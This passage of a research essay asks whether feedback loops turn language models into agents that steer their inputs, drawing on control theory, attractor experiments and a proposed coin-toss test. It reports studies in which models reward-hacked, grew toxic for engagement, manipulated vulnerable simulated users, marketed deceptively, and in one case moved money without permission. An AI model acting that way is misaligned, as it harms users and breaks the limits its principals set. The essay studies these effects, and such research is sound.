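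Directed information tells these cases apart. At each turn, it counts what the model's bits so far reveal about the user's next bit, beyond what the user's own earlier bits reveal:

I(X → Y) = Σ I(X₁, …, Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁)

When the user repeats the model, the loop carries 10 bits from model to user and 0 bits from user to model. When the model repeats the user, it carries 0 bits from model to user and 9 bits from user to model.

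In both cases, the information flowing in the two directions adds up to the mutual information. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, describe this as a conservation law and extend it to stretches of any length. For example, a user who sends one bit a turn can share at most 10 bits with the model in ten turns. If 9 of those bits come from the user's influence on the model, at most 1 can come from the model's influence on the user. They also prove that an agent's ability to influence what it observes can conflict with its ability to be influenced by those observations.

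Transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, applies a similar idea to one step of a long-running process. It measures how much the past of X improves a prediction of Y's next value, compared with a prediction from Y's past alone.

Neither measure proves influence, even though both are directional. A falling barometer improves the forecast even for someone who knows all the past weather, so the transfer entropy from barometer to storm is positive, but pushing the needle down by hand wouldn't cause a storm. Likewise, if a model and its users react to the same news and the model reacts first, information will appear to flow from the model to the users.

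Empowerment measures how much a system's actions can influence its later observations. It is the maximum mutual information between the two over all ways of choosing the actions. The actions are set from outside, as in an intervention, so a hidden common cause can't inflate the measure. The original 2005 definition covered actions fixed in advance. Abel and colleagues prefer a 2011 version that uses directed information and lets the system react to observations as they arrive.

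The mouse on the ice slips to the wrong square one time in four, so its choice between left and right gives it 0.19 bits of empowerment. If it slipped half the time, its empowerment would be zero. If it slipped three times in four, its empowerment would be 0.19 bits again, because heading left would take it to the right-hand square three times in four.

Empowerment can't detect adaptive steering because it stays the same when the effects of the mouse's actions are reversed, whether or not the mouse changes direction in response. It also doesn't depend on whether the mouse likes cheese. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it can both influence its observations and be influenced by them. Both a language model in an interaction loop and a thermostat would meet this condition.

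### What a bit of feedback can buy

A controller that observes a system can do more than one that acts blindly. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much more. Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards, and C the controller's reading of X. Control usually involves confining a system to fewer states, so they consider how much the controller reduces the system's entropy:

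H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

Here ΔH_open is the largest reduction in entropy that any available action could achieve without a reading, from any starting distribution. Each bit the controller gathers allows at most one more bit of reduction.

Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a short proof. Taking a reading lowers the uncertainty about X by I(X; C) on average. The controller's action can then remove at most ΔH_open more. Anyone who hasn't seen the reading is at least as uncertain about the result as someone who has, so the total reduction can't exceed the sum of these two amounts.

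Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. Flipping a random switch leaves it random, so ΔH_open is zero. A controller that can see the switch gathers one bit, and it can remove one bit of uncertainty by flipping the switch whenever it is on. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, it gathers 0.53 bits and can remove the same amount. A controller may also fall short of the limit. If the switch had an 80 per cent chance of being off to begin with, the same sensor would gather 0.36 bits, but flipping the switch whenever the sensor reads "on" would remove only 0.25.

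The limit applies to the advantage of feedback over acting blindly, so a system whose loop carries little information can still have a large effect. Some actions produce the same result whatever the state was. For example, a supervisor who closed all banks would make the number of future bank runs perfectly predictable without examining any of them beforehand.

A loop that carries a lot of information doesn't guarantee control either. Touchette and Lloyd say that control requires the ability to limit entropy, but that this ability isn't enough. In the example, a controller that always leaves the switch on removes as much uncertainty as one that always leaves it off, so a preference between them has to come from something other than entropy. Later work broadened the analysis from entropy to more general costs, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), but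 somebody has to specify those costs.

### How many bits it takes to keep something steady

The data-rate theorem applies to systems that move away from their target when left alone. If the error is multiplied by a factor *a* at each step, a controller needs more than log₂ *a* bits per step on average to keep the error within bounds.

Suppose the controller's information places the error somewhere in an interval of length L. By the next step, the interval has grown to aL. A message with M possible values can identify which of M equal parts contains the error, which leaves an interval of length aL/M. This is shorter than L only if M is greater than a, so the message must carry more than log₂ a bits for the uncertainty to shrink.

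If the error doubles at each step, the controller needs more than 1 bit per step. If the error grows by 10 per cent at each step, it needs about 0.14 bits per step. One yes-or-no answer every seven steps is enough in the second case, because the error grows by a factor of only 1.95 in that time and one answer can halve it.

*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) gives the minimum number of possible messages needed when every message must come from the same fixed list. That number is one more than the whole-number part of the growth factor a. A system that doubles at each step therefore needs three possible messages. A system with a growth factor between 1 and 2, as many real systems have, needs only two, which is one bit a step.

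If disturbances have a known maximum size, the controller only needs information about which side of the target the system is on. It keeps a bound on the error, pushes the system towards the target by an amount that depends on this bound, and then updates the bound. When errors grow by 50 per cent a step and disturbances are at most 1 unit, this method eventually keeps the system within 4 units of its target. When errors grow by 90 per cent a step, the limit rises to 20 units. For disturbances that are occasionally enormous, Kostina and colleagues have the controller use some of its bits to check whether the error has exceeded the bound. If it has, the controller searches larger and larger intervals until it locates the system.

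In a system with several parts, only the unstable parts add to the information needed to hold it steady. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the required rate for linear systems as the sum of the logarithms of the growth factors above 1. In the bank-run example, small errors near the forecast of 0.6 grew by 22.5 per cent a month, so holding the system there would take about 0.29 bits a month. Holding it near 0.1 or 0.9 takes none, because errors there shrink by themselves.

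The number of bits needed to control a system depends on how unstable the system is, and it can be very small. A thermostat keeps a house warm through a switch that carries one bit at a time, while a security camera may send millions of bits a second to a recorder without controlling anything.

A feedback loop can carry enough information but deliver it too late. If an error grows by 10 per cent a day, stabilising it takes about 50 bits a year, which a single sentence could supply. But a controller that received all 50 bits once a year would be useless in practice, because any disturbance just after one correction would grow more than a quadrillionfold before the next.

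When the channel is noisy, the chance that the controller is still mistaken about an old message must also fall fast enough to offset the growth of the error in the meantime, according to *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization of a linear system over a noisy communication link*. A channel that is accurate on average may not meet this condition.

All these results give necessary conditions for control. A model can't stabilise something if too little information reaches it, or reaches it too late. But having plenty of information doesn't mean a model will steer, because it can use all of that information to improve its predictions.

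### Who moves whom

The claim that a tighter loop makes a model pull harder on the world leaves out that the world also pulls on the model. The heating example in active inference had both effects, and a general version gives a formula for the outcome. It is only an illustration. Suppose there are two ways to explain a formula, and a model uses one of them with frequency m, while people use it with frequency w. The model learns from people at rate k, and people pick up the model's habits at rate g:

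dm/dt = k(w − m)

dw/dt = g(m − w)

While both change, the quantity g·m + k·w stays constant. They therefore meet at

(g·model + k·world) / (g + k)

where "model" and "world" are the starting values. If the model starts at 0.8 and people start at 0.2, they meet at 0.26 when k is 9 and g is 1, and at 0.74 when the rates are swapped. If k is zero, people move all the way to 0.8. The model's belief then works as a goal, as a fixed prior does in active inference.

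Faster learning by the model thus reduces its influence. Doubling both the rate at which the model follows people and the rate at which they follow it makes the two converge sooner, but at the same point. A tighter loop gives the model more influence only if people's rate rises relative to the model's. Kulveit and Hadshar expected continuous learning to tighten the loop, but it directly raises only k, the model's rate. Their post mentions that people and the model influence each other but doesn't compare the strength of the two influences.

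The model's influence is even weaker if people have other reasons for their habits. Suppose textbooks keep drawing people back towards 0.2. If the model learns, however slowly, both it and the people eventually return to 0.2. If it doesn't learn, and the textbooks influence people as strongly as it does, people settle halfway, at 0.5.

People may also react against a model. If k is 9 and people move away from the model at rate 1, their frequency falls from 0.2 to 0.125, at which point the model's frequency equals theirs.

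A belief can fail to adjust even when nothing is steering. For example, a misprint in a dictionary can spread even though readers' usage doesn't change it. Developers can also hold a belief in place by fine-tuning every new version of a model back to it, even if each version's pre-training tracks the web. In the 2024 conversation with Filan, Kulveit suggested that thinking about feedback might help to formalise the worry that language models will impose their creators' politics on society. That worry makes sense in the two-rate model, but the belief that prevails is the one the developers chose to keep.

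*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) also finds that relative speed matters when people change their behaviour to get a better decision from a model, as loan applicants might. If the model updates rarely, it leads and people adapt to it, but if it updates much faster than they do, they lead. Letting people lead sometimes produced better results for both sides, although the comparison covered only simple linear and logistic models. A forecaster gains from exaggerating only when it moves first, so a model that updates slowly may have more opportunity to exploit its influence than one that updates continuously.

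### The speed and size of actual loops

The following rough estimates assume that a model produces 50 tokens a second and that a token carries about 3 bits on average, although a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens would allow up to 16. They also assume an error message of 200 tokens for the interaction loop, a nightly update on a million conversations of 1,000 tokens each for the live-updating loop, and a corpus of 10 trillion tokens for the retraining loop.

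| Loop | Time for one trip | Information in the returning text | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.02 seconds | 3 bits | 150 |
| Interaction, with a software tool | 10 seconds | 600 bits | 60 |
| Live-updating | 1 day | 3 billion bits | 35,000 |
| Retraining | 1 year | 30 trillion bits | 1 million |

On these assumptions, the slowest loop also carries the most bits, so ranking the loops by speed nearly reverses their ranking by bits carried. But the figures include all the text that comes back, and most of it may have nothing to do with the model. The model produces every token that returns in the token loop, while its share of the text in the retraining loop depends on how much of the web it has written or influenced.

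The best recent estimate of machine-written text online comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. They combined two AI detectors and corrected for the detectors' error rates, using texts of known origin and pages from before 2022. They estimate that 24 per cent of pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

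The increase was uneven across sites. On the best-connected sites, those that other important sites link to most, 11.6 per cent of pages had machine-written text, compared with 27.5 per cent on the least connected, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. The two least connected groups of sites accounted for 79 per cent of the overall increase. Developers who prefer well-connected sites would therefore collect a smaller share of machine-written text than the overall figure.

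Estimates of AI use vary widely by kind of text. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit that detected AI use in about 9 per cent of American newspaper articles from summer 2025. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) reports earlier estimates of roughly 40 per cent for news contributions on Medium and Quora, over 5 per cent for new English Wikipedia articles, and 2.5 per cent for Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024.

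None of these figures measures how much one model contributes to its successor's training data. The 24 per cent is a share of whole pages, includes human writing that a model only edited, and combines the output of every developer's models. If half the text on those pages came from models, and one developer's models wrote a quarter of that, the developer's share of the text would be 3 per cent. Filtering would reduce that share, but people who had picked up the model's phrases would add influence that no detector could find. A share of this size can spread habits from one generation of models to the next, and larger amounts can degrade later models. In the two-rate model, however, a share this small corresponds to a world that changes mostly for reasons other than the model's output.

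By contrast, when developers train a model by reinforcement learning on its own attempts at a task, the model writes nearly all the training text. This loop is fast and carries a lot of information, but it is a poor test of how a loop affects a pure predictor, because the reward trains the model to do more than predict.

Speed matters more for learning which outputs have which effects. Suppose one way of phrasing an answer makes users' replies more predictable by a hundredth of the standard deviation between replies. Distinguishing this effect from chance would take about 160,000 conversations, half with each phrasing. A service with a million conversations a day would have enough in four hours, while a developer who could only compare each model generation with the next might get one comparison a year.

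This is a better reason to expect fast loops to produce steering than the number of bits the loops carry. But the data have this effect only if training credits each phrasing with the replies that followed it, through a reward or selection among copies.

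## What language models do when run in loops

Most experiments that run a language model in a loop keep its weights fixed. They can show where the text drifts and whether it returns after being disturbed, but any steering they show must come from earlier training, the prompt, or something the model picked up in its context.

### Paraphrases of paraphrases

In the simplest loop, a model receives its last output with the same instruction every time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight chat-tuned models paraphrase English sentences, then paraphrase the results, for 15 rounds. Each model fell into a two-step cycle in which every version resembled the one from two rounds earlier. GPT-4o-mini, for example, alternated between "safeguard" and "protection" in a sentence about the American filibuster, with small changes to the surrounding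 words.

Wang and colleagues measured the cycle by taking the average edit distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, and subtracting it from 1. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama3-70B 0.60. The cycle probably has two steps because the instruction forbids repeating the last version. If B is the most likely rewording of A, and A is the most likely rewording of B, the text alternates between them. When the prompt also included the version before last and required something different from both, the cycle had three steps.

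The cycle persisted under some disturbance. Without edits, the score on a set of longer texts was 0.77. Changing 5 per cent of the text after every round lowered it to 0.73 for synonyms, 0.66 for random insertions and deletions, and 0.62 for word swaps. Switching between four models or four prompts didn't break the cycle either. The score can't show whether the loop corrected the edits, which would be the weakest kind of regulation, with a resting cycle but no target. It compares a disturbed text with its own recent past, not with the undisturbed text, so a program that copied its input unchanged would score about 0.9 under the same edits without correcting any of them.

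The paraphrases also became easier to predict over successive rounds. A system that was making its own inputs more predictable would be expected to show the same trend, but here the text drifted towards predictability without steering. The experimenters drew ten candidates in each round and passed on the most probable one, choosing it for its own probability regardless of its effect on later rounds. When they passed on less probable candidates, the cycling weakened.

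### Chains of retelling

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran six chat-tuned models in chains of 50 steps. At each step, a model received the previous text and had to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. The chains started from 20 human-written texts, with five runs for each, and the researchers tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

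For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of the chain from the value at the start:

final = I + s × initial

If s is between −1 and 1, running chain after chain would bring the property to I/(1 − s), which they call the position of an attractor. They define its strength as 1 − s. For example, if I is 300 characters and s is 0.4, texts of any starting length would end up at 500 characters, and the strength is 0.6.

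Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. Toxicity fell quickly to nearly zero. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Results after one step did not reliably predict later results. On one task, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after the first step but more toxic after nine.

A high strength can mean that the later texts in a chain no longer depend on the first one. A program that ignored its input and printed a random page from a fixed book would have an s of about zero, and so a strength of about 1. This may partly explain why continuing a text scored highest, since a continuation need not repeat anything from the text before it. The chains therefore show drift to common forms, in which texts that start at different values end near the same one, but like a marble rolling to the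 bottom of a bowl, they get there without aiming for it.

Perez and colleagues also compared the base and chat-tuned versions of Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B. The base models, which had only been pre-trained to predict text, had attractors too, so a loop can have them without reinforcement learning. One would expect this of a plain predictor, because its rollouts drift towards the kinds of text to which it assigns the highest probability. Tuning moved the attractors towards shorter and more difficult texts, strengthened the attraction for toxicity and weakened it for difficulty. It hardly moved the attractors for toxicity and positivity, perhaps because the developers had already removed much toxic text from the training data.

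Drift can be uneven. In a preliminary run for *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), a story retold 50 times changed in bursts separated by long stable periods. The word "magic" remained almost to the end, while "learn" disappeared within a few retellings.

### Models in conversation with themselves

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models, a report on their testing, describes 200 conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4. Each conversation lasted 30 turns and began with a prompt such as "You have complete freedom". The copies nearly always turned to the nature of consciousness, and used the word an average of 96 times per transcript. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the end most of the conversations were about cosmic unity, often in emoji (one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji) or nearly empty messages.

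Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and wrote that it had emerged without intentional training. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of automated safety tests, including some that had given the model a harmful task. Very different starting points can therefore lead to the same state.

When the researchers explained the set-up to Claude and gave it the transcripts, it described such conversations as positive and joyous. That is weak evidence that the model was steering towards them, since it would probably describe many other kinds of conversation in the same way. In another of Anthropic's tests, the copies could end the conversation at any time, and they did so after about seven turns, before they reached the blissful stage. This counts somewhat against steering but doesn't rule it out, since politeness learned in training could also explain the early endings.

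Amplification is a simpler explanation because it doesn't require a preference for the final state. *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the conversations to image generators that repeatedly copy their own pictures until a slight bias becomes a caricature. If each copy of Claude answers with slightly more warmth and wonder than it received, the loop gain is above 1, and the tone intensifies until it reaches a limit.

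Later versions of Claude end their conversations with themselves differently. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, 32 per cent of Opus 4.1's conversations ended in bliss, but none did from the 4.5 models onwards. Sonnet 4.6's and Opus 4.6's conversations instead dwindled to single emoji in 66 and 57 per cent of cases respectively. Mythos Preview most often talked about uncertainty, and 55 per cent of its conversations ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't end. The loop was the same for all these models, so the differences must come from how Anthropic trained them.

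### Different models, different resting places

Models other than Claude also have habitual endings. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with another model. They converted each reply into 384 numbers, chosen so that similar texts have similar numbers, and removed the part that depended on the topic. When models debated copies of themselves, different models' replies started close together, then moved apart as each model's replies moved towards their own region. This also happened when neither speaker had a side to defend, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

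Ko and Geiping's score for how well the regions separate is less convincing evidence than the diverging paths and the repeated runs. It divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own endpoints. They read any value above 1 as separation, and every model passes. But the average squared distance between two groups already includes the spread of both, so the score can't fall below 1. Two groups with equal spread lying on top of each other would score 2, and four of the eight listed models score less than that.

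When different models debated, one often shifted more than the other. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A model can have this influence without steering its partner. In the two-rate model of people and an AI adjusting to each other, the side that changes more slowly has more effect on where they converge, and the same may be true of two AIs.

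The blog post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes similar conversations among many other models, with 30 turns and five opening prompts. GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and procedures. In one conversation, the author forbade frameworks, versions, code and decision trees, and asked for natural talk. The copies complied at first, but by turn 22 they had produced a branching decision procedure. This resembles regulation, because the behaviour returned after an instruction had suppressed it. When the prompt also set rock climbing as the topic, three runs stayed on climbing but analysed it with the same step-by-step precision.

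Some of the looping may come from the format. Developers tune chat models to answer a user, and these conversations have no user. Two copies of GPT-5.2 each kept offering to tailor advice if the other supplied details, until one replied that it had no job to describe.

The endings don't necessarily reflect the models' preferences, even though no user is choosing the topic. Small choices can each follow a local habit and still lead to a state that nobody would have chosen. A commenter on the same post illustrated this with someone who eats every crisp in the bowl although they are already full.

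### What tuning contributes

The post suggests that long self-conversations may carry models so far from their chat training that they revert to base-model behaviour. It investigates this by running the same conversations on successive checkpoints of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate stages.

After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the conversations became repetitive. At one checkpoint, all five repeated the same paragraphs word for word. After the next stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the conversations were more varied and included programming tutorials and fantasy stories. Early in reinforcement learning, the copies discussed physics and gene editing. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations had turned into meditative exchanges of leaves and hearts.

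Repetitive text compresses more, so compression gives a rough measure of how repetitive the transcripts are. A commenter found that most of the leading models' transcripts compressed about 9- to 12-fold, while those from OLMo's supervised fine-tuning checkpoints compressed 17- to 57-fold.

These results don't fit the fallback theory very well. The checkpoints share a base model, so conversations that were returning to its behaviour should have ended in similar ways. However, the post only covers checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning onwards, and five conversations per checkpoint is a small sample. Still, the comparison suggests that later training can change how the conversations end, even when the looping procedure stays the same.

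Base models also talk about themselves less than chat-tuned models do, so a loop has less self-talk to amplify into a blissful conversation about consciousness. *As a Language Model* (2026) compared eight pairs of base and chat-tuned models on prompts that invited them to talk about themselves. The average score for self-reference was 0.72 for base models, 1.27 for tuned models without the usual chat formatting and 1.90 with it. In a small informal test, *minimal prompt induction of self talk in base llms*, a base model given an empty or one-word prompt produced no structured output in about 20 tries. It began to speak in roles consistently only after a brief instruction.

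### Feedback from an environment

In 2024 Alexander Pan and colleagues studied the interaction loop in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In one experiment, a model wrote Twitter posts, saw its earlier ones and tried to make the next ones more engaging. The posts became more engaging and more toxic over the rounds, although nobody had asked for toxicity. In another scenario, an agent that had to pay an invoice received an insufficient-funds error and moved money from a different account without permission.

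Both are cases of steering, since the model produced its outputs for their effects on engagement or on the payment. The steering is probably adaptive as well. If calm posts had brought more engagement, and the model could see this in its context, it would presumably have written calmer ones. But the goal came from the prompt. The loop supplied information about what worked, with no instruction to avoid the harmful methods.

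In later experiments, the feedback changed the models' weights. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Marcus Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained by reinforcement learning on the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. The models learned to steer users in this continually updating loop because training rewarded them for the users' reactions.

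Feedback can steer a model without reinforcement learning in the narrow sense. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou had models compete for simulated customers, voters and social media readers, then trained them to imitate the messages the audience had preferred. In one case, sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14 per cent. The models learned by imitation, as in pre-training, but from texts the audience had selected for their effect. That selection steered the models, as selection did in Krueger and colleagues' tests with copies of small learners.

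### Why deployed agents don't settle the question

Companies now sell language models that run commands, read the results and change their plans. These agents aren't clear evidence that a loop makes a predictor agent-like, because the training text and the prompt can already explain why such a model pursues a task, as they did for the smuggler, and reinforcement learning adds a third explanation.

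An agent that gets an error message when installing a program may try another version. Its pre-training text included many examples of people fixing errors, and its prompt included an instruction to install the program. Its developers also trained it on examples of completed tasks and used reinforcement learning to reward sequences of actions that ended in success. Its second attempt is therefore not evidence that the loop created the tendency to respond to errors.

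Removing one of these influences leaves the others. An agent without a task in its prompt keeps the habits it learned through reinforcement learning. A base model connected to the same tools has no such habits, but it can still imitate a programmer who doesn't give up.

Chat tuning could suppress a tendency to make inputs more predictable, as well as create one. A chat-tuned model that shows no such tendency therefore provides little evidence about pure predictors. Claude's early exits from conversations with itself are weak evidence for this reason. Developers train chat models to be brief, polite and willing to stop, and any of these habits could hide a different tendency.

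Even base models may no longer be a clean comparison. In *As a Language Model*, base models included disclaimers about being an AI in 12 per cent of their answers, probably because their training text now includes answers from chatbots trained with rewards.

Only two of the experiments on faster loops used models trained only to predict: Perez and colleagues' chains run with base models, and the informal test of unprompted text. Neither found steering, but neither tested for it. More of the work on slower loops uses prediction-only models.

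### Training on the text of earlier models

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small pre-trained language model, on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned the next model on text the first had generated, and so on. Each model was trained only to predict text. Later generations produced some text to which the first would have given a very low probability, and became worse at predicting real articles. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits that had tails of different colours.

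When each language model is trained on the previous one's output, rare things disappear first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain village, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly generates a new corpus of 1,000 sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the village is 37 per cent. If none does, the village is missing from the next model's training data, and later generations cannot recover it. Fybish and Susnjak describe how a similar loss can occur in other predictive systems, where a model's decisions shrink one group's share of the training data each time, until the group may vanish from it.

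How the programs generated text added to the effect. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for likely continuations instead of drawing them at random, so each generation favoured common phrases from the start. Wang and colleagues' rule for choosing paraphrases had a similar effect within a single context.

Model collapse is drift. The corpus becomes easier to predict as it loses variety, but training doesn't favour any candidate weights for causing this. The later models are also worse at predicting human text, which would be odd if the process served prediction.

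Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that collapse depends on discarding the old data. When they added each generation's text to the original corpus instead of replacing it, small language models trained on children's stories stopped getting worse. For linear regression, they proved that replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, while accumulating it keeps the error below about 1.64 times its original size. Shumailov and colleagues had also found that their models deteriorated only slightly when they kept 10 per cent of the original data in every generation.

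Keeping the old data doesn't prevent all the damage. If the pool of text grows but developers can train only on a sample of fixed size, the share of human-written text in the sample shrinks. Joshua Kazdan and colleagues found a slow decline in this case, not a sudden collapse. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved for simple models that if a fixed share of the training data is synthetic, even 1 per cent, larger training sets can stop improving performance.

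The web is closer to accumulation than to replacement, because old pages remain available to developers as machine-written ones are added. The old text anchors the loop, like the textbooks that keep drawing people back to their earlier habits, without anyone measuring an error or applying a correction.

### Models that read about AI

A model may also come to behave the way its training text says AI systems behave. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), using two sets of synthetic documents about Claude. One set claimed that Claude often exploits flaws in how people score it, and the other claimed that it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour but didn't demonstrate it. Models trained on the first set became more likely to flatter users and to look for ways round a test. The usual further training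 for chat models removed the most serious of these behaviours.

A year later, Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the same idea from the start of training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, they trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on corpora with different amounts of writing about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Extra documents about bad behaviour made the models choose misaligned actions more often in test scenarios. Extra documents about good behaviour reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent. Chat tuning reduced these differences but didn't eliminate them.

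This is the best evidence that a prediction about AI can come true by entering a training corpus, and some of it comes from models trained only to predict. A base model that continues a story about an AI draws on the descriptions of AIs in its training data. If people then write about how it behaved, their accounts become training data for the next model, which completes the feedback loop.

However, the experiments cover only half of that loop, because researchers wrote the documents, or instructed models to write them, and added them to the corpus. To show steering, an experiment would need a model or training process that favoured certain texts about AI because of their effect on a successor. Without that, the effect is self-fulfilling in the same way as the bank-run forecast made from old records.

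### How people's language has moved

The retraining loop also runs through people, who may pick up a model's words and use them in their own writing. Changes in writing are easy to find, but they are hard to interpret because people also use models to help them write. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts for words that suddenly became more common after the release of ChatGPT, and estimated that language models had helped to write at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts from 2024. The estimate doesn't show whether the authors' own vocabulary changed.

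Speech is better evidence. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Hiromu Yakura and colleagues studied transcripts of hundreds of thousands of podcast episodes and academic YouTube talks. After ChatGPT's release, speakers used words that it favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more often than earlier trends predicted. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that a model helped write, but use of these words also rose in unscripted podcast conversations, where this is less likely.

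In the two-rate model, these findings mean that people follow language models at a rate above zero. They don't show how that rate compares with the rate at which models follow people, and they cover only a few fashionable words, which are a small part of a language. They also aren't evidence of steering, since nobody has reported a training process that favoured "delve" because listeners would repeat it.

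## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

Researchers have rarely run a pure predictor with its outputs feeding back into its inputs, then given a similar model the same inputs without the feedback. Without that comparison, it is hard to say what the feedback itself adds. A small model in a toy world would be enough for a first attempt.

### A world made of coin tosses

In each round of the toy world, the model gives a probability that a fair coin will land heads. A program draws a guess from that forecast, tosses the coin, and writes the result and the guess into the context. The model then forecasts a digit from 0 to 7 before the environment supplies it. The digit is always 0 if the guess was heads, and all eight digits are equally likely if it was tails. Training scores the coin and digit forecasts by log loss, but does not score the guess.

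The most accurate forecast for the coin is always 50 per cent, but guessing heads more often would make the digits easier to predict. The digits follow the rule from Oesterheld's toy model, except that the predictive model's own guess determines what follows.

Before the experiment, the model trains on transcripts in which a random program guessed heads or tails. Guessing heads leads to zeros in half of the transcripts and guessing tails does in the other half, so the model has to infer the rule from context. Because the guesses are random, the transcripts contain no agent trying to get zeros that the model could imitate, and the guesses carry no hidden information that could lead the model to treat its own guesses as evidence.

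The quiet guess is the one that brings zeros, and the noisy guess is the other one. Heads should be the quiet guess in half the runs and tails in the other half, in case the model has a slight bias towards one of the words. The main measurement is the model's lean, the percentage of quiet guesses minus 50.

### Four factors

The loop exists only in live runs, where the model's guesses determine the digits. In a recorded run, the model receives the coin results, guesses and digits from another model's live run, so its own guesses have no effect.

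This control has a precedent in psychology. In 1963 Held and Hein linked two young animals so that both saw the same things, but only one animal's movements determined what they saw. Only that animal developed adequate vision. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) built a version for Atari games in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An active agent played the games, and a passive agent trained on the same data in the same order. The passive agent usually played much worse. In a variant, both agents started with the same trained weights, and the passive agent then trained on games played by the active one. The passive agent's performance still fell quickly in all but the easiest games.

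Ostrovski and colleagues attribute most of the gap to wrong estimates about actions that the active agent rarely took. The same could happen in the coin world, because a model trained on a recording with few noisy guesses learns little about what follows them. The experiment therefore has to compare the two models' leans, since the live model could forecast better than its recorded partner without steering.

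The two models also need different starting weights and different random numbers. Otherwise the second model could make the same guesses as the first, so the recorded digits would always match its own guesses and the loop would not really be cut. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) likewise uses a different random seed for the agents that learn from recordings.

*The weights.* They either stay frozen during the run or keep updating.

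To block the training signal, the training program treats everything in the context as fixed data, so it follows only the fitting term. To let the signal pass, the program also makes each guess more or less likely according to the loss on the digit that guess affected, which estimates the steering term by trial and error. In a recorded run, the model's guesses aren't used, so this rule adjusts them according to the loss on digits they didn't affect and should produce no consistent lean. When the weights are frozen, the signal counts as passing if the model was previously trained this way in a live loop.

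Selection among copies, or the economic competition that Hudson mentions, could still transmit the signal. Experimenters therefore have to choose the learning rate and other settings in advance, using recorded text, and report every run instead of keeping only the best.

*Capacity and delay.* The environment can follow the guess in 100, 80 or 50 per cent of rounds and choose between quiet and noisy at random in the rest, so the loop carries at most 1, 0.53 or 0.19 bits per round respectively. The guess can affect the digit in the same round, or 4 or 16 rounds later. The model's earlier transcripts should include all of these arrangements.

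### The choice test

A choice test offers the model two equally accurate outputs, one of which makes later data easier to predict. In the coin world, forecasts of 60 per cent for the quiet side and 60 per cent for the noisy side are equally accurate, and each scores 0.02 worse than the honest 50 per cent. A model that is merely inaccurate should err in both directions equally often, whereas one that steers towards predictability should err towards the quiet side. The penalty for exploiting influence is larger in Krueger and colleagues' two-number test, so a learner with a weak tendency to steer might not show it there.

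If the signal passes, the model should lean as far as the forecast that minimises its combined loss on the coin and the digit. That forecast gives the quiet side a probability of 70 per cent at 0.19 bits, 78 per cent at 0.53 bits and 81 per cent at 1 bit. If the training program credits each guess only with digits from the next eight rounds, the lean should appear at delays of 0 and 4 rounds but not at 16. If the loop alone were responsible, this cut-off should make no difference.

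### The reversal test

After 2,000 rounds, the environment swaps the rule without notice, so the other guess now brings zeros. A model that steers adaptively should start to prefer that guess. Murray-Smith and colleagues quote a similar idea from the psychologist William James, who wrote that intelligent agents change what they do when conditions change but still reach the same end.

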